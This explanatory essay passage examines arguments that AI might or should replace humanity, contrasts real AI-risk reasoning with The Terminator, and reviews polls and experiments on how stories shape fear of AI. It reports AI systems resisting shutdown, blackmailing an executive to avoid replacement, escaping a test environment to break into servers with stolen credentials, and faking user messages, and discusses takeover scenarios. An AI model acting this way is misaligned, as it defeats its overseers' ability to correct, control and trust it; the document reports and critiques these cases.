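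The views of Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, are known mainly through other people's accounts. The physicist Max Tegmark heard him argue with Elon Musk at a party and described his position in *Life 3.0* (2017). According to the passage quoted in Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*, Page sees digital life as a "natural and desirable" stage in the history of the cosmos and is almost sure that things will go well as long as people leave digital minds free. He called Musk a "specieist" for preferring humans to future digital life, according to a press report quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024). The word likens favouring one's own species to favouring one's own race.

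Page's accusation contains a good argument. If a digital mind could suffer as much as a person, it would be hard to justify ignoring its pain just because it ran on silicon. This is a reason to treat digital minds well, but not to let them replace us, because if it doesn't matter what a mind is made of, human minds count fully too.

### Is it inevitable?

Sutton gives the clearest argument that replacement is inevitable. He says that no government or consensus runs the world, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works and won't stop at human level, and that over time the most intelligent things will gain resources and power.

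The first step is true, but countries don't have to agree about everything to agree on one restriction. They phased out most of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer without forming a world government. AI would be harder to restrict because it is worth much more money, so the ozone example shows only that Sutton's conclusion doesn't follow automatically. The last step repeats the gorilla problem and has the same weakness, since power depends on more than intelligence. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports a similar objection from the AI researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who agreed with much of what Sutton said at an event there. He thought Sutton's picture of technology as an ecosystem was hard to reconcile with the idea that intelligence means dominance.

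Sutton's conclusion is also weaker than it sounds, because he predicts succession to either AI or AI-augmented humans. The second might not be replacement.

Even if some kind of succession were certain, people could still influence which kind. Patel pointed out that the Nazis were human, and that nobody would happily hand them the future for that reason. Sutton replied that most people have little influence over the world now, and that he is open to change because he thinks the present situation is "pretty bad". That is a reason to want improvement, but it doesn't show that AI would bring any. Patel answered that a Russian who was fed up with the tsar still had good reason to ask what kind of change a revolution would bring before supporting it.

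Sutton also said that change should be voluntary. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI will take over whatever people think, because those who object haven't volunteered. Even so, by February 2026 he was urging people to embrace AI with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure" in the abstract of a talk, Sutton (2026), *The future of AI*.

### From natural to good

Hendrycks also expects natural selection to favour AI, but he finds no comfort in calling AI the next step in evolution, which makes it sound like progress. He argues that evolution isn't for the good of the species, or even of the individuals in it, because selection favours whatever leaves more copies.

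Trees in a forest, for example, grow tall to avoid being shaded by their neighbours. They all spend energy on trunks they wouldn't need if they had all stayed short, and none gets more light in the end, so the forest as a whole is worse off. For most of history, roughly half of all children died before adulthood, mostly from natural causes, and few people think doctors were wrong to interfere. Smallpox was also a product of evolution, and people deliberately drove it to extinction.

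Calling replacement by AI "natural" doesn't support either side. If machines that displace people are part of nature because people evolved and then built them, then people who refuse to be displaced are part of nature too.

Schmidhuber's version appeals to complexity instead of nature, but he doesn't explain why more complexity would be better. A tumour with a hundred mutations is more complex than one with ten, but it isn't better. Evolution doesn't always increase complexity either, and many parasites are simpler than their ancestors. Sutton asks people to set aside their own interests and take "the point of view of the universe", but as far as we know the universe has no preference between stars, people and computers. An October 2025 essay, summarised in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, accuses people who hold such views of believing that might makes right. This is a reasonable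 criticism of anyone who thinks AI would deserve to win just because it could, but it is unfair to Sutton, who wants change to be voluntary.

### Could the successors matter as much as we do?

One argument that replacement wouldn't be a loss is harder to answer than the appeal to nature. If trillions of AI systems could exist, each able to feel more joy, affection and curiosity than any human, it isn't obvious why that future would be worse than one with a few billion people.

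The argument only works if the systems are conscious. An AI civilisation that felt nothing could be full of discoveries and monuments that nobody enjoyed. Moravec expected robots to become conscious by simulating themselves and their surroundings, but a car's navigation system also models the road ahead, and few people think it has experiences. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025) write in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* that scientists increasingly take seriously the possibility that AI systems might soon be sentient, which could mean that their interests sometimes outweigh ours. But there is no agreed test for sentience, and asking the systems doesn't settle the question, because a model that learned from human writing can describe feelings whether or not it has any.

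The AI successors' lives would also have to go well. Schmidhuber expects a great variety of AI systems to be continually trying to survive amid "intense competition and collaboration". Such competition doesn't select for happiness, and a system driven by constant fear of deletion might outcompete a contented one. Successors also might not value what we hope they would. Schmidhuber suggests that curious AI systems would find life fascinating. Yudkowsky and Soares reply in their online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a system that only wants simple explanations for what it observes could give itself endless easy puzzles, without art, conversation or people. That would seem hollow to us, but the system would not have the goal of avoiding such an existence.

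A rough calculation shows how much depends on these conditions. Count the value of the human future as 1. Let p be the chance that AI successors are conscious and q the chance that their lives are good if they are. Suppose that a good AI future is worth 10 and a miserable one −10. Ignoring the harm done to people along the way,

expected value of replacement = p × [10q − 10(1 − q)]

If p is 50% and q is 80%, this comes to 3, which is better than the human future. It drops to 0.6 if p is only 10%, and to 0.5 if p stays at 50% but q falls to 55%. These numbers are invented and nobody knows the real ones, so acting on them would be reckless. There is also little reason to hurry. Schmidhuber himself says the universe will last many times its current age of 13.8 billion years, and finding out whether machines can feel could take a century and still take less than a hundred-millionth of that time.

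The comparison also leaves out the obvious alternative of having both. If people kept Earth and AI had the rest of the solar system, the total in the first example would be about 4 instead of 3. Earth receives only a tiny share of the Sun's light, so the AI civilisation would still have almost all of it. Someone who cares only about total happiness might still want AI to have Earth's share too, if AI could turn it into more happiness than people do. For everyone else, rich AI lives are a reason to create successors but not to remove people.

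The Intrinsic Perspective's *How to prevent the coming inhuman future* rejects the comparison. It argues that a future has moral worth for us only if we can recognise it as human, because our judgements stop making sense when applied to, say, a planet-sized mind or a being that can copy itself endlessly. This is a good reason to distrust confident claims about how wonderful such a future would be, but a weaker reason to give it no worth at all. Our lives matter even though a medieval monk might have found our world unrecognisable.

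### Going extinct and being extinct

Philosophers who study extinction distinguish the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct, much as others distinguish dying from being dead. Going extinct could involve eight billion painful deaths, or none if everyone freely chose not to have children. The state of being extinct is the same in both cases, because no people are left.

Nearly everyone agrees that the suffering and early deaths would be terrible. Some philosophers think nothing else about extinction would be bad. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns argues that under a moral theory based on principles nobody could reasonably reject, extinction wouldn't be wrong if it had no unwanted effects on people alive at the time. This view still gives strong reasons to prevent an AI catastrophe. Extinction might even be worse for its victims than the number of deaths suggests, because people in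 other disasters can take comfort in knowing that somebody will carry on.

Others think that being extinct would be a further loss, and perhaps a much bigger one. Derek Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99% of people and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only the second war would prevent all future generations from existing. The astronomer Carl Sagan estimated that 500 trillion people would live if humanity lasted another 10 million years, with a steady population of about 5 billion and lifetimes of 100 years. Later estimates that include digital people in space go as high as 10⁵⁸. A smaller group, including the philosopher David Benatar, thinks an empty world would be better than ours because it would contain no suffering, but most of them, including Benatar, oppose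 killing anyone to bring it about.

AI successors could make up for only some of these losses.

| What happens | Harm in going extinct | Loss from being extinct |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills everyone and feels nothing | Billions of deaths | All future experience, if nothing else conscious evolves |
| AI kills everyone and flourishes | Billions of deaths | Human lives and ways of living, though other good lives continue |
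| People freely stop having children, and AI feels nothing | Little or none, apart from a lonely last generation | All future experience, if nothing else conscious evolves |
| People freely stop having children, and AI flourishes | Little or none, apart from a lonely last generation | Human lives and ways of living, though other good lives continue |

If AI replaced humanity by killing people, its flourishing would do nothing for the people killed. It would be wrong for a hospital to kill an unhappy patient to make room for two happy ones, and most people would say the same about killing a species to make room for a happier one. A strict utilitarian could disagree in principle, but would still have to be sure that the successors were conscious and happy, and that the killing was necessary.

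The third and fourth rows are harder because nobody is killed. Many people would still hate the idea, and it's reasonable to take their wishes into account. But wishes about the distant future can't settle the question alone, since our ancestors would have objected to plenty about us. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler suggests that the loss might matter anyway, because valuing something usually includes wanting it to last. Friendship, dancing, family parties and jokes as we know them would all end with us. AI might have its own versions, but we could still mind losing ours, just as someone who loves a language minds its disappearance even though people will go on speaking others.

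Definitions can hide this disagreement. Nick Bostrom has used "humanity" to mean intelligent life that originated on Earth, and the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill count even non-biological descendants as "human" if they have at least comparable moral status. On either definition, AI could kill every living person without causing "human extinction". Two people who both promise to prevent human extinction may therefore disagree about whether AI should replace us.

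### Merging with AI

The biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg suggested a third possibility in PNAS in September 2025, that people and AI could become parts of one evolutionary individual. Something similar happened when two ancient microbes came to live together and gave rise to the complex cells that make up our bodies. People might provide reproduction and energy while AI handled information, according to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025).

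Humans and AI could evolve into a new kind of individual only if human–AI pairs differed from one another, reproduced as pairs and passed on their characteristics, so that natural selection worked on the pair. Using AI a lot wouldn't be enough. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (Rainey, 2023) describes how a law could bring this about. It would require everyone to carry an AI device, and parents to copy the contents of theirs to a device for each child. Pairs that led to more children would then become more common, and the human and the AI would gradually come to depend on each other.

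Rainey supports the idea with an experiment on bacteria. Sixty communities began with equal numbers of red and green cells. Every 48 hours, researchers kept the 30 communities closest to an even mix and used each to start two new ones. After 35 rounds, both colours remained. When the researchers chose communities at random instead, the green cells grew faster and took over completely. So a rule imposed from outside can make selection act on a partnership. The experiment didn't show the cells merging, though, and 35 human generations would take roughly 900 years.

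Inheritance is a bigger problem. A few companies update the AI on everyone's phone at once, even though a child's phone may start with a parent's apps. If most of what an assistant does comes from the latest update, parents pass on very little, and there are few lasting differences between families for selection to act on. Rainey has a related worry, that states or religious groups could control what people inherit.

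A later paper, Rainey's *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026), considers other routes. Rainey says that a central AI system which never reproduced could change how people evolve but wouldn't form a new individual with them. AI that copied itself could form a partnership with people, much as separate species do. Companies might make such a transition faster than families. A firm that stored its routines and decisions in an AI system could copy the system into new branches that hired new people, and these "offspring" would resemble the parent firm. Competition could then favour firms whose staff followed the AI's instructions. The Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026) makes clear that Rainey's paper sets out how to recognise such a transition and doesn't predict one.

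Humans might not be in charge of the result. In every known transition of this kind, the parts lost much of their independence. One of the two ancient microbes gave rise to the cell's nucleus, which controls the cell, while the other became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy and has lost most of its genes. Rainey warns that people could end up in the mitochondrion's position, and that having created AI would not protect them. Hochberg says such a change is not "necessarily threatening", because earlier losses of autonomy produced more complex and stable forms of life. This again treats what is natural as good. Stability benefits the whole, but a person might reasonably prefer not to be a component. The Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025) says the two biologists want people to steer towards cooperation while keeping human agency,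 and past transitions give little reason to expect both without deliberate effort.

A merger also would not necessarily create a richer mind. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, points out that becoming one unit of evolution is different from becoming one thinking individual, which would need further organisation. A human–AI pair could reproduce together and still have no experiences beyond those of its parts.

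Merging with AI counts as replacement if the AI does the thinking and deciding. If people use AI much as they use writing, and can still change it or give it up, humans remain the dominant intelligence. If AI makes the decisions while people have children and keep the power on, it has replaced them and probably disempowered them, even though their descendants are alive and may be quite content.

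## How does the argument differ from The Terminator?

*The Terminator* (1984) and *Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991) are mostly chase films about robots that travel through time. The events that resemble those in arguments about real AI happen before the chases, and the characters only describe them.

In the second film, a company called Cyberdyne supplies the US military with computers that fly stealth bombers without crews. The bombers perform perfectly, so Congress pays for Skynet, a system that takes human decisions out of strategic defence. Skynet goes online on 4 August 1997, learns at an accelerating rate and becomes self-aware on 29 August. Its operators panic and try to switch it off. Skynet fires missiles at Russia because it knows the Russian counterattack will destroy its enemies in America. Three billion people die, about half the world's population in 1997.

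The survivors fight Skynet's machines for three decades under John Connor. By 2029 they are winning, so Skynet sends a robot assassin, the Terminator, back to 1984 to kill Connor's mother before he is born. In the sequel it sends another to kill him as a boy. Both fail, and the second film ends with the heroes destroying the research that would have produced Skynet.

### Does Skynet hate people?

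People who worry about real AI often say that the difference is motive. In a 2021 interview, the journalist Kelsey Piper called it ridiculous to imagine robots that "develop a deep loathing for humanity" and come to shoot everyone. When a teacher asked the physicist Stephen Hawking about "Terminator-style" evil AI, he answered that the real risk "isn't malice but competence". The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology, reprinted the exchange on its website.

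Skynet never expresses hatred in the first two *Terminator* films. A writer who posts as skluug pointed this out on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2022, and suggested that critics may be thinking of *The Matrix*, in which a machine calls humanity a plague. In Slow Boring's *The case for Terminator analogies*, the journalist Matthew Yglesias adds that the two *Terminator* films explain the war differently. In the first, Skynet "saw all people as a threat", including the people it was defending. That resembles a badly specified goal, because a system ordered to eliminate threats has counted its owners among them. In the second, people do threaten Skynet, because they are trying to turn it off.

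The second version is close to the shutdown argument, but in that argument a system stays on to finish its task. Skynet's task is to defend the United States, and it saves itself by getting the United States destroyed. Yglesias says that Skynet can't achieve its goals if it is dead, but neither film specifies those goals. Skynet therefore seems to want survival for its own sake, an animal drive that Zador and LeCun say machines have no reason to have. So skluug is right that Skynet's motive isn't hatred, but it isn't quite an instrumental goal either.

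### Feature by feature

The films differ from each of the three routes to extinction, disempowerment or replacement in different ways.

| | Skynet | Indifferent goals | Natural selection | Gradual displacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motive | Survival | Completing some other goal | None needed | None needed |
| Consciousness | Sets off the war | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| Number of systems | One | One, or many copies | Many competing lineages | Many ordinary systems |
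| Speed | 25 days from activation to nuclear war, then a 32-year conflict | Unknown, possibly very fast | Many AI generations | Years or decades |
| Physical form | Missiles, then armed robots | Whatever works | Whatever people copy, or whatever copies itself | Office software, factories and police systems |
| What people do | Hand over the weapons, panic, then fight | Train a system whose goals they can't check | Copy the systems that bring them an advantage | Choose AI because it is better or cheaper |
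| Could resistance work? | Yes | Probably only before the AI can win | Yes, while people control copying | Yes, while employers and governments need people |

After Skynet's supposed hatred, critics most often mention its awakening. Future of Life Institute's *The Top Myths About Advanced AI* criticizes articles that suggest robots will kill us because they have become conscious or evil. "Self-aware" can mean having experiences, which the shutdown calculation doesn't require. It can also mean knowing facts about yourself, such as that you are a computer program and can be switched off. A system needs that knowledge to plan around its off switch, but unlike Skynet, it wouldn't have to gain it at a particular moment. Current models already have some of it. For example, the models that blackmailed an executive in Anthropic's tests had read that he was about to replace them.

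The robots in The Terminator are also less important than they look. Skynet, the AI that controls them, has no body and never appears on screen in the first two films. In Slow Boring, Matthew Yglesias quotes a BBC article that reassured readers that AI was a long way from being able to control a body. He calls this a red herring, since a computer can fire a missile. A superhuman AI might act mostly through ordinary software, or through people it had paid or deceived.

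A real takeover could still be violent. The AI researcher Paul Christiano has described a scenario in which AI systems seek influence. A journalist contrasted it with *The Terminator*, taking "influence" to mean influence over people's opinions. According to skluug, Christiano replied that controlling the military was a central example of what he meant.

The films ignore the fact that Skynet's nuclear war would have wrecked much of the electricity grid and the factories that made its chips, at a time when people still ran nearly all of them. A system that could plan would wait until it no longer needed human support, which was one of RAND's four requirements. The film is more realistic about human survival. As in RAND's analysis, some people survive the nuclear war, and Skynet is still trying to kill them 32 years later.

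### What the films get right

The government gives Skynet control of its weapons, so Skynet doesn't have to seize them. In the first film, a soldier from the future describes the defence computers as "hooked into everything, trusted to run it all". In the Australian Human Rights Institute's *How would AI actually kill all humans?* (2026), the computer scientist Toby Walsh raises a common objection to stories about AI takeover. He says that the paperclip story confuses intelligence with power, because a machine that wanted to cover the planet with paperclip factories would need planning permission, and protesters would block the bulldozers. That is a good objection to a machine that starts with only a clever plan, but it has less force against one that already runs the missiles.

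The way Skynet gets this power is also believable. The unmanned bombers do well, so the military automates the next thing, and each success makes the following step look safer. Nobody in the story decides to give up control of the world. Congress can infer very little from the bombers' good record about how a much more capable system will behave when someone tries to turn it off, but it's easy to see why politicians would find that record convincing.

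Armed forces have moved some way toward letting machines decide whom to kill. *James Cameron tried to warn us* (Kellman and Bahr, 2026) describes Lavender, an Israeli system that ranks people from 0 to 100 by how likely they are to be militants. The Israeli military says that analysts and senior officers examine the targets independently, so Lavender only informs the decision to kill. The protection this offers depends on how carefully the officers check. In 2016 the American general Paul Selva used the phrase "the Terminator conundrum" for weapons that could make life-or-death decisions before people had agreed on rules for them.

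Cameron now worries most about the speed of modern war. In GamesRadar+'s *James Cameron thinks AI "superintelligence" is one of three "existential threats"*, he says decisions might have to be so fast that only a superintelligence could make them. Suppose a missile will arrive in six minutes and a committee needs ten to decide. The country can either risk responding too late or let a machine respond. Its rivals face the same choice, as in Hendrycks's example of leaders at war.

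For this reason Yglesias prefers one part of the weaker third film, *Terminator 3: Rise of the Machines* (2003), to *Terminator 2*: the revelation that blowing up Cyberdyne only delayed Skynet. He argues that sabotage can destroy a research project but can't remove the competition between the American, Russian and Chinese militaries that made somebody want it. In the 2019 sequel, *Terminator: Dark Fate*, the heroes have prevented Skynet for good, but a different military AI, called Legion, starts a war anyway. This is much closer to Hendrycks's argument about competition than anything in the first two films.

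Skynet's attempt to avoid shutdown also has a small real counterpart in the models that got round a shutdown to finish their maths problems. A more dramatic incident in July 2026 quickly became known as "Skynet Day". An OpenAI model escaped from the closed environment where the company was testing it, reached the internet and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company. Kellman and Bahr make clear that this was not Skynet. The break-in shows that a system got out of an enclosure its developers expected to hold it, but not that it was trying to survive or to harm people.

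### What a story needs

Cameron reportedly got the idea for *The Terminator* from a fever dream, not from thinking about the future of AI. The film needed an enemy the audience could see, and Arnold Schwarzenegger is easier to show on screen than a computer network. It also needed a fight that people could win. skluug thinks this is probably why Skynet hardly does anything clever, apart from its trick with the Russian missiles, even though the first film calls it "a new order of intelligence". skluug says the honest description of a hostile AI that really was superhuman would be "worse than Terminator".

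In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom called this kind of distortion "good-story bias". If our sense of which futures are realistic comes partly from films, television and novels, we will tend to overestimate the probability of events that make good stories, because they feel familiar. His example is that hardly anyone has seen a film in which humanity suddenly goes extinct, with no warning and no successor. Such a film wouldn't be much fun to watch, but he thought this outcome might be much more probable than heroes driving off an army of robots.

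Bostrom suggested correcting for the bias by raising our estimates of dull outcomes and lowering our estimates of exciting ones. He thought this might also raise the total risk of an existential catastrophe, presumably because films so often end with humanity saved. The bias is a reason to distrust a feeling that a scenario is realistic or far-fetched, but we can't use it to work out how far to adjust our estimates, and a dull scenario can also be improbable.

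Good-story bias also applies to some of the arguments that Bostrom helped to make popular. One brilliant machine that hides its intentions and then outwits the whole world makes a more gripping story than a long fall in labour's share of income. Someone who takes this bias seriously should therefore suspect they pay too little attention to gradual displacement, which has no villain, battle or date on which humanity loses.

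### Better and worse matches

Stories about created beings that might replace us are older than computers. In Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), Victor Frankenstein refuses to make a mate for his creature because their descendants might threaten the human species. He fears reproduction outside human control, as do people who worry about feral AI.

"The Machine Stops", a 1909 story by E. M. Forster, is the best match for gradual loss of control. People live alone in underground rooms where a vast Machine supplies their food, air, music and conversation. Eventually nobody understands the whole Machine, and people begin to worship it. When it starts to break down, they can no longer repair it or live without it, and the underground civilisation dies. The Machine has no plan and never rebels. Forster's people die because the Machine fails, whereas Kulveit and colleagues, in *Gradual Disempowerment*,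 fear an economy that works very well without people.

Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", combines two of the routes. A company makes artificial workers out of something like flesh, and customers buy them because they are cheap. Governments use them as soldiers. People have nothing left to do and stop having children, so humanity is already dying out before the robots revolt. The robots then revolt out of anger and kill everyone except one man, which makes the ending fit the argument much less well than the beginning. They also discover that the secret of making more robots has been lost. They revolted too early, while they still had the dependence on humans that Butler noticed in 1863.

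*2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968) is the film that best illustrates instrumental goals. HAL 9000, the computer that runs a spaceship, learns that two astronauts are planning to disconnect it. It believes this would endanger the mission, so it kills four of the five people on board. Unlike Skynet, HAL has a task that gives it a reason to stay on. But the film still gives HAL a human trait, since it says it is afraid when the surviving astronaut shuts it down. A superhuman AI also presumably would not lose to one man with a small hand tool, as HAL does.

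In *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), the United States gives control of its nuclear missiles to a computer, Colossus, and seals it inside a mountain so that nobody can interfere with it. Colossus joins its Soviet counterpart and takes over the world to prevent war, which is more or less what its makers wanted. When they secretly try to disable the missiles, it finds out and kills thousands of people as a warning. The film ends with Colossus still in charge and most of humanity alive but disempowered.

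The machines in *The Matrix* (1999) keep people in tanks as a source of electricity, whereas the real arguments mostly concern AI that has no use for people. The film's scheme would also waste energy, because a human body gives back less than its food contains. Unlike *The Terminator*, though, the film does capture the possibility that people could lose all control over their world without ever noticing, while living apparently normal lives.

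The standard example of a machine that hates humanity is the military supercomputer in Harlan Ellison's story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967). It kills everyone but five people, whom it keeps alive to torture. None of the three routes leads to this outcome, because an AI that was indifferent to people would waste resources by torturing them.

### "It is still fiction"

Some critics accept the comparison with *The Terminator* and use it against the people who worry about AI. They argue that removing the time travel and replacing hatred with indifference makes the story more sophisticated but no less imaginary, because nobody has observed a superhuman AI, let alone one that took over. In Scientific American, Zador and LeCun say that the machine that will do anything to survive has become almost a "natural law of science fiction". Walsh calls the scenarios "fantastical".

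The comparison with *The Terminator* has some merit, because detail can make a story more convincing without making it more likely to come true. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* contains a long fictional account of an AI called Sable that escapes and destroys humanity. The account helps readers picture what the argument means, but, like the story of Skynet, it isn't evidence for the argument.

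A danger is no less likely because it has appeared in fiction. H. G. Wells wrote about invading Martians in 1898 and atomic bombs in 1914, and only the bombs turned out to be real. To judge whether the bombs were plausible, readers in 1914 would have had to ask what physicists knew about radioactivity. Similarly, the argument about AI depends on claims that people can examine separately, such as whether capable systems resist shutdown and whether developers can control what goals they learn. Researchers have begun testing current models for resistance to shutdown. Nobody has tested the claim that a superhuman AI would defeat humanity, and critics are right that it rests on reasoning and analogy.

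Some sceptics also use the films less carefully than the people they criticise. R Street Institute's *Terminators aren’t coming for us yet, so chill over AI*, a September 2026 column by Steven Greenhut, mentions a British group's count of 1,664 real incidents in 2026 in which AI escaped its users' control. In one, an AI system inserted fake messages from its user to make it look as if the user had agreed to something. Greenhut says this reads like the moment before Skynet wakes up. He argues that legislatures have no hope of controlling such complicated systems, since they struggle to modernise the computers that handle driving licences. That may be a reason to doubt new laws, but it gives little reason to worry less about AI.

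Zador and LeCun accept that armies of superintelligent robots might one day fight a third world war, and they think this kind of danger deserves more attention than a robot rebellion. Their claim that the robots will stay under human command "even in the worst case", rather than take orders from Skynet, is also a prediction about machines that don't exist yet.

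## Do stories of hostile AI shape what people expect and how AI behaves?

Skeptics often say that people who fear AI could end humanity have seen too many films, while those who fear it complain that films make a real danger sound silly. Both assume that stories change what people believe, which is plausible but hard to measure. Public fear of AI has also changed in ways that films alone can't explain. There is now better evidence that stories affect AI systems, which learn from human writing, including fiction.

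### How a story could change minds

People tend to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. In 1973 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people whether K is more often the first or the third letter of an English word. Most chose the first, because words like "kitchen" are easier to think of than words like "ask", but K is more often third. Bostrom's good-story bias works the same way, except that the examples come from films.

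Hearing the same kind of story repeatedly could also change what seems normal. From the 1970s, the communication researcher George Gerbner argued that people who watch a lot of television come to see the world as more violent because television shows so much violence. A later review of two decades of such studies found an average correlation of about 0.09 between viewing and beliefs, so viewing accounted for less than 1% of the variation in people's beliefs. Even that may overstate television's influence, since people who already fear crime may stay at home and watch more television.

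Journalists and politicians can use a famous story as shorthand. Saying "Skynet" is quicker than explaining why a system might resist shutdown in order to finish its task. Images from films also reach people who have never seen the films, through stock photos, memes and conversation. This makes experiments difficult, because researchers who show people a clip can't find a comparison group that has never come across the idea of a robot uprising.

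### Killer robots

Governments and campaigners disagree over whether to ban weapons that choose and attack targets without human control, which campaigners and now the news media call "killer robots". In 2018, the political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter published the best-known experiment on whether science fiction influences opinion about these weapons, as other scholars had assumed. They surveyed people for the experiment and described it in an article for Good Authority, a politics website.

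Young and Carpenter found that people who had seen more films about frightening armed AI were more opposed to autonomous weapons. This is only a correlation, and people who already dislike military robots may also enjoy films in which the robots are the villains. But the researchers also reminded a randomly chosen group of popular culture before asking for opinions, and the link was stronger among heavy viewers who got the reminder. This is better evidence that films can affect opinions, at least when people have just been thinking about films.

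The label "killer robots" seems to matter less. In another survey, Carpenter told some people about the "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots" and others about a campaign to ban fully autonomous weapons, and support was about the same in both groups. Carpenter concluded that campaigners were "channeling popular concern about autonomous systems, not manufacturing it", although the phrase did seem to affect media coverage. A film image might therefore help get a subject into the news without changing readers' opinions.

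People outside the United States also fear AI weapons. Bode et al. (2024), in *Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence*, surveyed people in France, India, Japan and the United States. Respondents knew little about military AI but tended to view it negatively, and they mostly supported regulation. The survey can't separate the influence of films from ordinary dislike of machines that kill, especially since people in all four countries watch American films.

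Other experiments suggest that a single exposure does little by itself, or that its effect depends on the story. In a nationally representative survey, researchers gave people different texts about AI along with pictures of virtual assistants, household robots or menacing film AIs. The pictures affected support for AI only in combination with the texts. In another experiment, people who watched a full-length film with a humanoid robot in a main role had a clearer understanding of such robots afterwards than people who watched a different film. The researchers linked this understanding to greater openness towards the robots. Several surveys have also found that science fiction viewing predicts attitudes to AI, but these findings have the same problem as Young and Carpenter's correlation.

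### What the British public had in mind

In *Scary Robots*, Cave, Coughlan and Dihal (2019) asked a nationally representative UK sample about eight common narratives about AI, four hopeful and four frightening. Respondents were most familiar with the narratives about automation, followed by the idea that AI would become more powerful than humans. Only two narratives, that AI would make life easier and that it would extend life, made people more excited than concerned.

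When the researchers asked what AI was, 42% gave a plausible definition and 25% thought it meant robots. We would expect so many people to answer "robots" if they had learned about AI from films, but they might also have been thinking of factory machinery or robot vacuum cleaners. The survey also predates ChatGPT, which has since given hundreds of millions of people a different idea of AI.

Britain's Royal Society raised similar concerns in a 2018 report on AI narratives. It said that popular portrayals too often give AI a human-like body and swing between utopia and disaster, which could misinform debate and affect research funding and regulation. The Society reached this judgement by drawing on workshops with experts, and did not measure the stories' actual effects.

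### Fear rose long after the films

Films can't explain when the public came to fear extinction from AI. If they were the main cause, the fear should have been common for decades. In 2016, 32 years after *The Terminator* came out, only 5% of Britons chose robots or AI when asked to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction. The figure jumped in 2023, after six years of tracking, according to YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase* (2023). By then people had tried ChatGPT, and prominent scientists had signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The films may have made those warnings easier to imagine.

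The pattern in the United States is similar. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals who worry about this rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. Both groups grew up with largely the same films, so politics and news are more likely explanations for the gap.

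Lack of experience with AI doesn't explain the fear very well either. In an April 2023 YouGov survey, 63% of frequent users of AI tools were concerned about AI ending the human race, compared with 37% of people who didn't use them. Frequent users probably differ in other ways, such as being younger, so using AI may not have caused their concern. But the result doesn't fit the idea that people fear AI mainly because they know it only from films.

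### What the polls are measuring

The headline figures vary widely, mostly because the questions do.

| Poll of Americans | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, April 2023 | Concerned that AI will cause the end of the human race? | 46% |
| YouGov for Yahoo, October 2025 | Likely that AI will destroy humanity? | 53% |
| The Argument, May–June 2026 | Likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI? | 27% |
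| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival? | 73% |

The 27% and the 73% are compatible because people can be concerned about something they think is unlikely, and "could potentially threaten" is a much weaker claim than "will go extinct". Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) came out three weeks after Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic had put extinction in the headlines. Another poll that month found that 63% feared AI could end humanity, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026).

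Answers to such questions may not reflect settled beliefs. In the Yahoo poll of 1,770 adults, reported in Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day*, 53% thought it likely that AI would destroy humanity, and 61% thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence. These figures add up to 114%, so at least 14% of people must have called both likely. The two answers are compatible, because a badly designed system could cause a disaster without being cleverer than people. But that isn't the usual argument about superhuman AI, and some people may have been reacting to each question separately.

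Believing in the danger doesn't make it a political priority either. The Argument, a magazine, polled 3,008 registered voters, and 6% ranked AI among their top two issues. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that another 25% thought extinction likely but didn't rank AI that highly. So more than nine in ten of those who expected AI to end humanity ranked at least two other issues above it. Roughly two-thirds of the voters who did put AI in their top two didn't expect extinction, so they were presumably worried about something else, such as jobs.

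### Do warnings themselves change opinion?

Researchers have tested the effects of news stories about extinction more thoroughly than the effects of films about it. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read about its immediate harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines increased concern about catastrophe, so even brief exposure can have an effect. They didn't reduce concern about present harms, which worried people more than catastrophe did.

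This is good evidence against the common complaint that talk of extinction distracts from problems such as discrimination and disinformation. It doesn't show how long the effect lasts. Parliamentary time is also more limited than concern, so a government could worry equally about both dangers and still pass a law about only one.

A live event may have more influence than a headline. In March 2026, Nate Soares discussed his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* at Harvard. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compared 89 people's answers from before and after the event. Of those who knew little about the subject beforehand, 60% raised their estimate of the risk and nobody lowered it. No self-described experts raised their estimate, and 20% lowered it. The whole audience's median estimate afterwards was 70%.

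People who choose to attend such a talk aren't typical of the public, and no comparison group heard a different one. Some may also have given the answer they thought the organisers wanted. Still, the difference between newcomers and experts suggests that people without a settled view are easy to persuade. Films may have the same effect on people who see them before hearing any of the arguments.

### Do films make people fear the wrong thing?

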